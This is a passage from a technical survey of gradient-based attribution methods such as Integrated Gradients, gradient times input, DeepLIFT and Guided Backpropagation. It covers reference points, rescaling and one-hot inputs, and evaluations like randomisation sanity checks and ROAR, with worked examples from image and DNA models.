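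Morasso and colleagues define a neutral point as one on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of one half. This differs from requiring a near-zero score because, if the score is a probability, a value near zero means that the network is confident in the other class. They look for a boundary point that lies among the data and is as close as possible to the input. Their algorithm starts from the input and repeatedly steps towards a random example of whichever class currently has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the two probabilities get closer. On artificial data, including simulated brain images with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290, it found boundaries that matched those of existing methods. On one spiral-shaped dataset, it agreed with an exact method where another visualisation tool was wrong.

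With the closest boundary point, all the scores came out positive, which Morasso and colleagues present as an advantage. It follows from the geometry and has a price. The shortest route to the boundary runs along the gradient there, so for a linear score $F$ with its boundary at zero, each feature gets

$$F(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

A square can't be negative, so no feature can count against the class. Morasso and colleagues recover the sign by inspecting the average gradient and the difference from the reference point separately. The formula also gives the same scores as treating the direction of the weights as the signal. In the earlier signal-and-distractor model, that approach assigned half the credit to the feature that contains only the distractor. The closest boundary point moves with a constant shift, but it depends on the units of the features.

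### Averaging over reference points

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random reference points, as Expected Gradients does, when no single one is compelling. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) takes the same approach for brain recordings, where activity at rest is rarely flat at zero and there is no obvious "absent" input. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT scores using shuffled copies of each sequence as reference points.

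Reference points drawn from the data shift along with the data, so these methods pass the test for any $m$ if both runs draw the same examples. Completeness also holds, but the scores now sum to the output minus its average over the reference points.

Averaging can also hide differences between reference points. In the original example neuron, the second feature scores −0.5 against a black reference point and 0.5 against a white one, and the average attribution over the two is $(1, 0)$. A reader who saw only this average would conclude that the second feature doesn't matter, when it matters in opposite directions depending on the reference point.

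Goh and colleagues tested noise as a reference point on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the most relevant regions with random pixels and tracked the class score; a lower area under the resulting curve is better. With zeros as the reference point, the area was 23.63 for DenseNet-121 and 22.87 for ResNet-152. With a single noise image, it was 21.51 and 21.05. Averaging over five noise images gave nearly the same areas as one (21.54 and 20.99) but made the heatmaps smoother.

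Their own method, SmoothTaylor, drops the fixed reference point altogether. It draws points $z$ by adding noise to the input and averages

$$(x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothTaylor reportedly produces less noisy heatmaps than Integrated Gradients and is more sensitive to the relevant pixels. It passes the shift test automatically because its reference points are built from the input. But it no longer explains where the output came from. Its derivation assumes that the output hardly changes between the input $x$ and a reference point $z$, so the scores sum to roughly zero. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the noise averages out and every feature's score approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

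### Matching the reference point in comparisons

Standard preprocessing for photographs makes zero the average colour. Suppose a researcher compares gradient times input on such data with Integrated Gradients from a black image. The two methods differ in how they treat the gradient, but they also measure from different colours. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient at the input and $\bar g_i$ for its average along the line, the gap between their scores is

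$$\mathrm{IG}_i - x_i g_i = (x_i - x'_i)(\bar g_i - g_i) - x'_i g_i$$

The first term is the effect of averaging the gradient, which the comparison is supposed to measure. The second comes entirely from the mismatch in reference points. For a background pixel in Tan's digits, $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are both −0.42, so the first term is zero and the second is the whole difference between the two methods' scores. Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of zero, and gradient times input gives it $-0.42\,g_i$.

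The fairer comparison described earlier fixes this by multiplying the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the input's difference from the competing method's reference point. This takes no more computation than gradient times input, and it passes the shift test whenever $x'$ moves with the data. In their DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequency of each letter as the reference point for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and for fairness they multiplied the gradient by the difference from the same frequencies.

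If the attribution method being tested averages over many reference points, the comparison method still needs only one gradient. The gradient at the input doesn't depend on the reference point $x'$, so averaging the product of the gradient and $x - x'$ over reference points is the same as using their mean. For Expected Gradients on data with every feature centred at zero, that mean is close to zero, so plain gradient times input is already the right comparison.

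Hesse and colleagues proved that gradient times input equals integrated gradients for networks without biases when the reference point is zero, which is the average colour in standardised photographs. With a black reference point, the two methods can disagree even in these networks, because the line from black to the input no longer passes through the origin.

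## Rescaled, one-hot and symmetric inputs

A constant shift and a change of units can both transform an input without changing a model's predictions. Methods that multiply by the input are at a disadvantage under the shift but have an advantage under the change of units.

### Changing the units

Suppose a model predicts a courier's delivery time in minutes as $2d + n$, where $d$ is the distance in kilometres and $n$ is the number of stops. For 10 km and 5 stops, it predicts 25 minutes. If the distance is given in metres instead, its weight must be divided by 1,000 to keep the prediction the same.

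| | Distance in kilometres | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $(10, 5)$ | $(10{,}000,\ 5)$ |
| Gradient | $(2, 1)$ | $(0.002,\ 1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(20, 5)$ | $(20, 5)$ |

The gradient ranks distance first in kilometres and last in metres. Gradient times input gives it 20 minutes either way. In a neural network, the experimenter multiplies feature $i$ by $c$ and divides every first-layer weight on that feature by $c$. All units then receive the same values as before. The derivative for the feature shrinks by a factor of $c$, which cancels in the product:

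$$(c\,x_i)\left(\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is correct here, since an extra metre adds less time than an extra kilometre. But it is in minutes per metre for one feature and minutes per stop for the other, so ranking the two makes little sense. Gradient times input puts both in minutes. Images mostly avoid the problem because all pixels share a unit. Changing the pixel range from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the whole gradient by 255, which doesn't change the ranking. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation, a routine step with tabular data, can change it.

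The next table sets this test beside the constant shift.

| Method | Constant shift | Feature multiplied by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | divided by $c$ |
| Guided Backpropagation | same | divided by $c$ |
| Gradient times input | changes | same |
| Integrated Gradients, reference point fixed at zero | changes | same |
| Integrated Gradients, reference point fixed elsewhere | changes | changes |
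| Integrated Gradients, reference point moves with the data | same | same |
| PatternAttribution, linear pattern | same | same |

A reference point of zero means the same thing after a feature is rescaled, because zero kilometres is also zero metres, but any other fixed number then refers to a different quantity. For $F(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, a reference point of 1 gives a score of 4. If rescaling doubles the feature's value and halves its weight, the same reference point gives 5.

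PatternAttribution passes because the covariance in its pattern grows by a factor of $c$ while the weight shrinks by the same factor. This requires re-estimating the pattern on the rescaled data. The method fails here if it reuses the old pattern, although doing so would have protected it under the shift.

The gradient and gradient times input each pass the test that the other fails, so the choice of test largely determines which method looks better. Many real unit conversions both shift and rescale the input. Converting the ice-cream model from the shift example to Fahrenheit changes 20 °C to 68 °F and lowers the model's weight, which is also its gradient, from 10 to 5.56. Gradient times input rises from 200 to 378. Integrated Gradients with the freezing point of water as its reference point gives 200 on both scales, since $5.56 \times (68 - 32) = 200$.

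### Affine scale invariance

Integrated Gradients gives the same score on both scales because it satisfies affine scale invariance, the axiom mentioned earlier. To state it exactly, let $T$ replace feature $i$ by $c\,x_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, and let $F \circ T^{-1}$ be the model that first converts the feature back. The axiom requires

$$A(x,\ x',\ F) = A\big(T(x),\ T(x'),\ F \circ T^{-1}\big)$$

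The gradient multiplied by $x - x'$ also satisfies the axiom, because rescaling multiplies the difference by $c$ and divides the gradient by $c$. The axiom is therefore no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to this comparison method, which takes much less computation.

The scaling half of the axiom first appeared in economics, in cost-sharing problems, where several users demand different amounts of a service and divide its total cost. *Cost sharing*, a paper on cost functions without derivatives, lists rescaling invariance among the properties of Aumann–Shapley prices, which an early application used to set telephone rates. Only the units are arbitrary in such problems, because zero demand always means no demand. Attribution needs the affine version because some inputs, such as temperature, also have an arbitrary zero.

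Friedman (2004) proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A path method raises the demands from zero to their final values along some path and charges each user for the cost that increases in their own demand add. In an earlier working paper, Friedman showed that the scale-invariant methods come from scale-invariant paths.

Under the serial cost method, a change of units can wrongly change the charges. The method raises all demands at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its final value. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$. Both demands rise to 1 together, then the second continues alone to 2, and the charges are $(0.5, 1.5)$. If the second user's unit doubles in size, the demands become $(1, 1)$ and the function becomes $2 x_1 x_2$. Both demands now rise together throughout, and the charges become $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight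 line, gives $(1, 1)$ in both cases.

Because of this dependence on the path, affine scale invariance is used in proofs that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties. The original argument relied on symmetry, which requires two interchangeable features with equal values to get equal scores. Critics then found other path methods that also satisfy symmetry, with paths that are straight when the features start and end at equal values and bend otherwise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* rules these out by adding affine scale invariance. If every feature changes, the problem can be rescaled so that each feature runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then forces the features to move together, and undoing the rescaling gives a straight line. The proof covers paths on which no feature reverses direction.

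Sundararajan and Najmi shift each problem to a zero reference point to borrow uniqueness theorems from cost sharing. Those theorems also require non-negative inputs and a non-decreasing function. Affine scale invariance lets them make the inputs non-negative by flipping a feature's sign where necessary. For the function, they write the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and assume that the attributions subtract in the same way. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* argues that a method can satisfy affine scale invariance, subtract in this way and still give negative scores on a cost-sharing problem. Cost shares can't be negative, so the borrowed theorems don't cover such a method.

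*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* repairs the argument by adding an axiom that rules out those negative scores. Only two of its four characterisations of Integrated Gradients use affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance also doesn't single out Integrated Gradients by itself, since Baseline Shapley satisfies it too. Baseline Shapley switches features from the reference point to the input one at a time and averages over all orders. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero reference point, Baseline Shapley gives $(170, 46)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(180, 36)$. Only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be in proportion to the features, here 5 to 1, when only the sum of the features matters.

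### One-hot inputs

With DNA, an attribution can change even though the data stay the same. Each position in a sequence is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the letter present (A, C, G or T) and 0 for the other three. Since the four entries sum to one, adding a constant to all four weights raises a unit's value by that constant whichever letter is present, and lowering the bias by the same amount cancels the increase.

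Suppose a unit reads one position with weights $(2, 0, 0, -2)$ and no bias. Adding 5 to each weight and subtracting 5 from the bias gives weights $(7, 5, 5, 3)$ and a bias of −5.

| Letter present | Unit's value, both versions | Gradient times input, first version | Gradient times input, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C or G | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| T | −2 | −2 | 3 |

In the second version, T appears to raise a value that it lowers relative to every other letter. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have the same problem if the reference point is all zeros. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two versions give different outputs on inputs that are not DNA. On all zeros, for example, they give 0 and −5. The case resembles the bank that hid its weight on gender by adding a term that was zero for every real applicant, but this can happen without anyone intending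 it. The predictions on DNA are the same for every value of the constant, so the training data can't determine it.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a fix in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the four weights. Because $\sum_a x_a = 1$,

$$\sum_a w_a x_a + b = \sum_a (w_a - \mu)\,x_a + (b + \mu)$$

The right-hand side is the same unit with centred weights and an adjusted bias. Both versions in the example become $(2, 0, 0, -2)$ with no bias, so they get the same scores. A filter that covers several positions needs a separate mean for each position. The identity fails wherever the entries don't sum to one, for instance where a network pads the ends of a sequence with zeros.

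Centring also gives the all-zero reference point a meaning. The unit's value there is $b + \mu$, its average over the four letters. More generally, the centred unit's value at $\alpha x$ equals the original unit's value at

$$\alpha x + (1 - \alpha)\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right)$$

so Integrated Gradients from zeros in the centred network follows a line from an equal mixture of the letters to the real sequence. Every point on that line has entries that sum to one.

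Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, correct the gradient and leave the weights alone. The data at each position lie on the plane where the four entries sum to one, and the unit vector perpendicular to it is $n = \tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Training says nothing about how the function behaves off the plane, so they remove the part of the gradient $G$ that points that way:

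$$G - (G \cdot n)\,n = G - \bar G$$

Here $\bar G$ is the mean of the four partial derivatives at that position. The correction takes one line of code and, for gradient times input, gives the same scores as centring the weights. For Integrated Gradients from an all-zero reference point, which they used, the two methods' scores can differ because the correction doesn't change the integration path, which still passes through inputs whose entries don't sum to one.

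The larger the angle between the gradient and the plane, the more of the gradient there is to remove. The angle is 0° for the first version of the example unit and 74° for the second. In a convolutional network trained on artificial DNA, about 5–15% of the positions in each map had an angle above 60°, and 20–40% had one above 30°. The angles were larger in networks that started training from larger random weights.

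The main test used 20,000 artificial sequences, each 200 letters long, containing known protein-binding patterns. Majdandzic and colleagues trained four networks 50 times each and compared the attribution maps with the true positions of the patterns. The correction consistently improved the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. Two of the three measures scored each position by gradient times input, so the benefit extends to that method.

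They call the improvement substantial. In an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, Majdandzic and Koo (2021) called it "quite modest, though very consistent", and the geometry supports this description for most positions. If a gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the plane, the correction can raise its cosine similarity to the truth by at most $1 - \cos\theta$. The angles at pattern positions in the workshop experiment had a standard deviation of about 25°, and at that angle the gain is at most 0.09. At 60° the limit is 0.5. Majdandzic and Koo also found a wider spread of angles in the background than in the patterns, so much of the correction's effect comes from removing false highlights.

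The evidence from real DNA is weaker. No one knows the correct attributions for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in, and corrected maps moved closer to it where the angles were large. But averaging 50 networks already cancels much of any random component, so removing that component from a single map should bring it closer to the average almost automatically. The result suggests that the component is random, since a systematic one would have remained in the average. The researchers rarely saw a map get worse and recommend always applying the correction, but they warn that it leaves other sources of noise untouched. The correction is unnecessary for methods that swap one letter for another and rerun the network, because they use only real sequences.

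The same reasoning applies to words, which can also be written as one-hot vectors. Subtracting the mean gradient over the dictionary is equivalent to subtracting the mean embedding from each word's embedding before taking the dot product, which *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* already does.

### Symmetries of the model

Some transformations leave the predictions alone without any adjustment to the model. A network that reads a heartbeat may give the same diagnosis wherever in the recording the beat starts. The attributions should then move along with the beat. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this requirement, equivariance, into a score. For a set $\mathcal{G}$ of symmetries $g$, it is

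$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \cos\big(A(g x),\ g A(x)\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the map for a transformed input always has the same direction as the transformed map for the original input.

They prove that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients score exactly 1 on this test if the symmetry only reorders the features and leaves the reference point unchanged. Suppose $F(Px) = F(x)$ for a reordering $P$. The chain rule then gives $\nabla F(Px) = P\,\nabla F(x)$, so the gradient and the input are reordered in the same way, and so is their elementwise product. Reordering never changes an all-zero reference point. The test therefore can't separate gradient times input from the plain gradient, or from Integrated Gradients with a zero reference point.

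It can expose a badly chosen reference point. The function $F = x_1 x_2$ doesn't change when the features trade places.

| Reference point | Integrated Gradients at $(2, 1)$ | Integrated Gradients at $(1, 2)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 1.5)$ | $(0, 2)$ | 0.66 |

With the second reference point, the scores at $(1, 2)$ should have been $(1.5, 0.5)$.

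Crabbé and van der Schaar tested classifiers of heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and photographs. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which measures the effect of shuffling feature values, failed because both use random reference values. In one example, moving a picture of a T-shirt changed the Gradient SHAP map but not the predicted probability. They say that Expected Gradients inherits the guarantee from Integrated Gradients. That holds only if the symmetry leaves the whole collection of reference points unchanged, and it won't if the collection is a few random draws from the data.

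A low score is evidence against a method only when the model is exactly symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a photograph classifier, designed to ignore rotations and reflections, throughout its training. Its predictions remained almost invariant, but its gradient did not stay equivariant. As with the manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues, the gradient can change a great deal while the output hardly changes. The asymmetry in the gradient map then comes from a real asymmetry in the model, which a smoother-looking map would not show.

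Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favour. A copy of the input image, used as an attribution, would score 1 because it moves with the image, even though it ignores the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar present their scores as one criterion among several.

Equivariance and affine scale invariance can require opposite results. The function $F(x) = x^2$ has the same output at 3 and −3. If flipping the sign of the input counts as a symmetry, equivariance requires the attribution to flip too. The gradient does, going from 6 to −6, but gradient times input fails because it stays at 18. Flipping the sign is also a change of units with $c = -1$, and affine scale invariance with a zero reference point requires the attribution to stay the same, so gradient times input passes and the gradient fails. Equivariance suits an attribution that represents a direction in input space, which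 should flip with the axis, while affine scale invariance suits one that represents an amount of output, which should stay the same.

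## Comparisons on image and DNA models

The formulas show when two methods can disagree, but not how often they do on trained networks. Saturation and thresholds, for example, harm gradient times input only if real inputs push the units into those ranges. The best-known experiments on this question are from 2017 and 2018, and later work has changed the interpretation of several of them.

### Turning one digit into another

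Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT by erasing parts of handwritten digits so that a network would classify them as different digits. For example, erasing part of the left side of an 8 can turn it into a 3. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy and used 1,000 test images of the original digit. Each method scored every pixel for the original and target classes. The researchers subtracted the target score from the original score and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image).

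The test measured success by how far the log-odds moved from the original class towards the target. In a softmax classifier, the log-odds of two classes equal the difference between their scores, so this was the same quantity that the methods had attributed.

Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, with either 5 or 10 steps. Shrikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that saturation and thresholds rarely cause trouble on MNIST. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative values that help tell two classes apart. DeepLIFT did best with the RevealCancel rule and worse with the Rescale rule in some layers. Both versions measured differences from a black image, so the advantage came from RevealCancel and not from having a reference point.

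A network that computes the smaller of two features shows what RevealCancel adds:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At $(3, 2)$ the output is 2. Gradient times input gives $(0, 2)$, as do Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule with a reference point of $(0, 0)$, although the output depends on both features being present. RevealCancel separates the ReLU's positive input, 3, from its negative input, −2. The positive input raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, an average of 2. The negative input changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by −2 if it is added second, an average of −1. Subtracting these averages from the direct contributions of 3 and 0 gives scores of $(1, 1)$.

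The digit test favours methods that use black as the baseline, because erasing a pixel makes it black. It also can't show whether a method assigns importance to missing strokes, since erasing pixels can't turn a 3 into an 8.

### Planted motifs in DNA

The second DeepLIFT experiment was a harder test of gradient times input. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and biologists want to know which motifs a trained network has detected. Shrikumar and colleagues generated sequences of 200 random letters and planted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers learned to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1.

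Gradient times input used the same reference point as the methods it was compared with, the background frequencies of the four letters. This also removes the ambiguity of one-hot inputs. The letter's four entries and the four frequencies each sum to one, so adding a constant to all four weights does not change the position's total score. For the letter A and frequencies of $(0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3)$, the earlier weights $(2, 0, 0, -2)$ and $(7, 5, 5, 3)$ both give a total of 2.

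For each test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution scores inside each match. A good method should give high scores to a motif that matters for the task, low scores to one that doesn't, and higher scores to stronger matches.

- **Gradient times input:** The scores jumped when the match strength reached about 7 and hardly rose after that. It could therefore give a weak match far too much credit. One sequence happened to contain CAGTTG, one letter away from TAL1's CAGATG.
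- **Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT:** The scores rose more gradually with match strength.
- **Guided Backpropagation times input:** It had the same jump as gradient times input. It also gave TAL1 positive scores on the question about GATA1 alone.

The jump is the threshold failure described earlier, and it occurs where a match becomes good enough to switch on the unit that detects the motif.

On the task that required detecting both motifs, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total attribution of zero or less. Requiring both motifs is much like taking the minimum of two features. Using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layer fixed the problem.

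Integrated Gradients tied with gradient times input on digits but performed better on DNA, probably because thresholds matter more in a motif detector. The evidence for DeepLIFT is harder to generalise. Using RevealCancel throughout the network worked best on digits but produced noisy scores on DNA, where Shrikumar and colleagues preferred the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers. They could see this because they had planted the motifs, but a biologist with real sequences would have to choose the rules without that check.

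### Removing random groups of features

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any kind of input and wouldn't depend on which pixels a method ranked first. They defined Sensitivity-$n$, which a method satisfies if, for every group $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i(x) = F(x) - F(x_{[S \to 0]})$$

where $x_{[S \to 0]}$ is the input with the whole group set to zero. With $n = 1$ this is the exact effect of removing one feature. With all the features in the group, it is completeness with a zero reference point.

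The earlier saturating network, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, shows why a method can do well for one group size and badly for another. Setting one input to zero leaves the output unchanged, which matches the zero attributions from Occlusion-1 and gradient times input. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1, so those attributions are wrong for the pair. The Integrated Gradients attributions, $(0.5, 0.5)$, correctly sum to 1 for the pair but are wrong for each feature alone.

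No method that Ancona and colleagues compared satisfies the property for every $n$ unless the model is linear, so they measured how close each one came. For each input and group size, they drew 100 random groups of features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in the output. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset, with groups ranging from one feature to about 80% of the features. The models included digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinearity, two photograph classifiers and two classifiers of film reviews.

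Gradient times input matched all the other methods on a shallow film-review classifier, which behaved almost like a linear model. Every method's scores predicted the effect of removing groups of words nearly perfectly, for almost every group size.

Occlusion-1 was best for single features but got steadily worse as the groups of features grew. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. In a ReLU network, the version of LRP they tested is the same as gradient times input, so their recommendation covers that method too. On the largest model, the photograph classifier Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

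The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the scores. A method that made every score in an image ten times too large would get the same correlation, so inflated scores like those in the DNA experiment could go unnoticed. Setting random groups of pixels to zero also produces speckled images that the network never saw in training.

### Randomising weights and labels

While removal tests alter the input, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) altered the network. It did more than any other paper to damage the reputation of Guided Backpropagation. A map that stays the same after the network has lost what it learned can't help anyone debug that network.

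The first of two tests replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned was left. It also randomised individual layers. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned any real relation between images and classes, so its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

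The gradient's maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed in the first test, even when all the weights were random. On a hand X-ray, its maps for a trained and an untrained network were virtually indistinguishable. Its maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception V3, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible in the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new scores also stayed high. But when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. These results support Sundararajan and Taly, who had objected to ignoring the signs in this kind of analysis.

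The product of gradient and input can look like the image because the image is one of its two factors. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by holding an input fixed and multiplying it by random vectors in place of gradients. For example, if 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are zero, multiplying the image by two unrelated random gradients gives two maps that are zero at those same pixels. The shared zeros alone give the maps' absolute values a rank correlation of about 0.98. If the random gradients are as often positive as negative, the expected correlation between the signed values is zero.

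An analyst viewing such a map in greyscale would see a clear digit and might trust it. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours is the sensible precaution, because it makes the disagreement between the two maps visible.

The NIPS referees for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) mostly praised its tests, but their published reviews raised several doubts. One referee thought the real problem with multiplying by the input was that it gives zero a special role, and regarded the map's resemblance to the image as a side effect. That role makes some sense for digits, where zero means no stroke, but less for photographs. The same referee questioned the test with shuffled labels, because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. The referees also doubted one of the paper's main analogies, which compares the failing methods to an edge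 detector. Convolutional networks do detect edges, so edges in a map need not be a mistake.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Guided Backpropagation's failure depends partly on the test images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct for both. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from anything an untrained network would produce. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained the network to name the object from one list of classes and ignore the other object.

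On these tasks, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps both changed with training. For the trained network, both highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while for an untrained network both covered the two photographs. This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The result fits the earlier finding that trained convolutional layers filter out some of the image before the method reconstructs the rest. But Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and tested no other methods. They also did not test whether the map changes when the user asks about a different class, which was the more serious complaint.

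*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation does worse than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the gradient in tests that randomise the model's weights. But Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants were substantially better than those three methods at predicting the effect of replacing parts of an image with a blurred copy.

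Their first explanation is that randomisation tests reward noise. The tests often use a similarity index that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. A method that returned pure noise would have a covariance of zero and so get an almost perfect result. Noise also helps a method that does contain information. Suppose two maps have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so that the factor is about 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map cuts it to 0.25. The method now appears more sensitive to the model, although its maps have only got worse. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, and gradient times input inherits the noise.

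The second explanation is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct map should leave it out both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomised some of the late layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals.

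Binder and colleagues' argument is a good defence of maps that change only a little when the upper layers are randomised, and it makes the tests useless for ranking methods. But it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay the same after *every* layer is random, when the lower layers no longer filter out anything they learned to ignore. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reported that gradient times input still showed a bird whichever layer of VGG-19 was random, while the paper's own method stopped showing it when any layer was random. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this difference doesn't necessarily make the paper's method better.

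*Playing the Network Backward* reran the test in 2026 and found that some maps still kept part of their structure in a fully random network. On VGG-16, maps from one LRP rule had a rank correlation of 0.34 in absolute value with the originals. The paper also measured how differently the trained and randomised networks distributed credit over the routes the backward pass took to the input. This difference rose sharply after the first randomised layer and soon levelled off near the value for fully random networks, even where the maps still looked alike. Similar maps can therefore come from different calculations, but failing to reflect the change is still a flaw in a map, because the map is what users see.

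### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used retraining to address the earlier objection that altered images may be unlike the training data. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels an attribution method scores highest with the average colour in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

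The control experiment showed that retraining was necessary, because most of the drop in accuracy came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images. A ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified only 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly when a random 90% of the pixels were removed. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact ones.

The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining, averaged over five networks. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

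| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter that ignores the model | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, using the gradient | 10.41% |

All three basic methods did worse than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores over noisy copies of the image, did far better, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was no better than random selection. Results were similar on photographs of birds and food.

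Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input. The result for Integrated Gradients can't be assumed to apply to it, because the two methods' scores differ greatly on a ResNet-50 with biases.

ROAR also measures something different from most removal tests. Hooker and colleagues checked it on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried the signal and all contained a shared source of noise. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly even when they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, because it had been using those features to cancel the noise. After retraining, accuracy held up until they began to delete the informative features, because a new model can learn to cancel the noise in another way. ROAR therefore measures whether the deleted features held information that was unavailable elsewhere. It doesn't measure whether the original model used them,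 which is usually what people want to learn from an attribution.

In photographs, information is nearly always available elsewhere, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours. A method that picks scattered pixels leaves their neighbours for the new network to use, while one that picks a solid region removes everything there. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects. Later studies found the same preference:

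- *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. With Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method was enough to bring it level with the best competitors.
- *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

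Srinivas and Fleuret warned that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole has the shape of a bird, and the network can still use it to identify the class. ROAR could then give a method a worse score for finding the object precisely.

Tests that don't retrain the model can also disagree with each other. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and the insertion test adds them first to an empty or blurred image. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found that the methods that rank best on deletion may rank worst on insertion, and vice versa.

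### Image benchmarks since 2024

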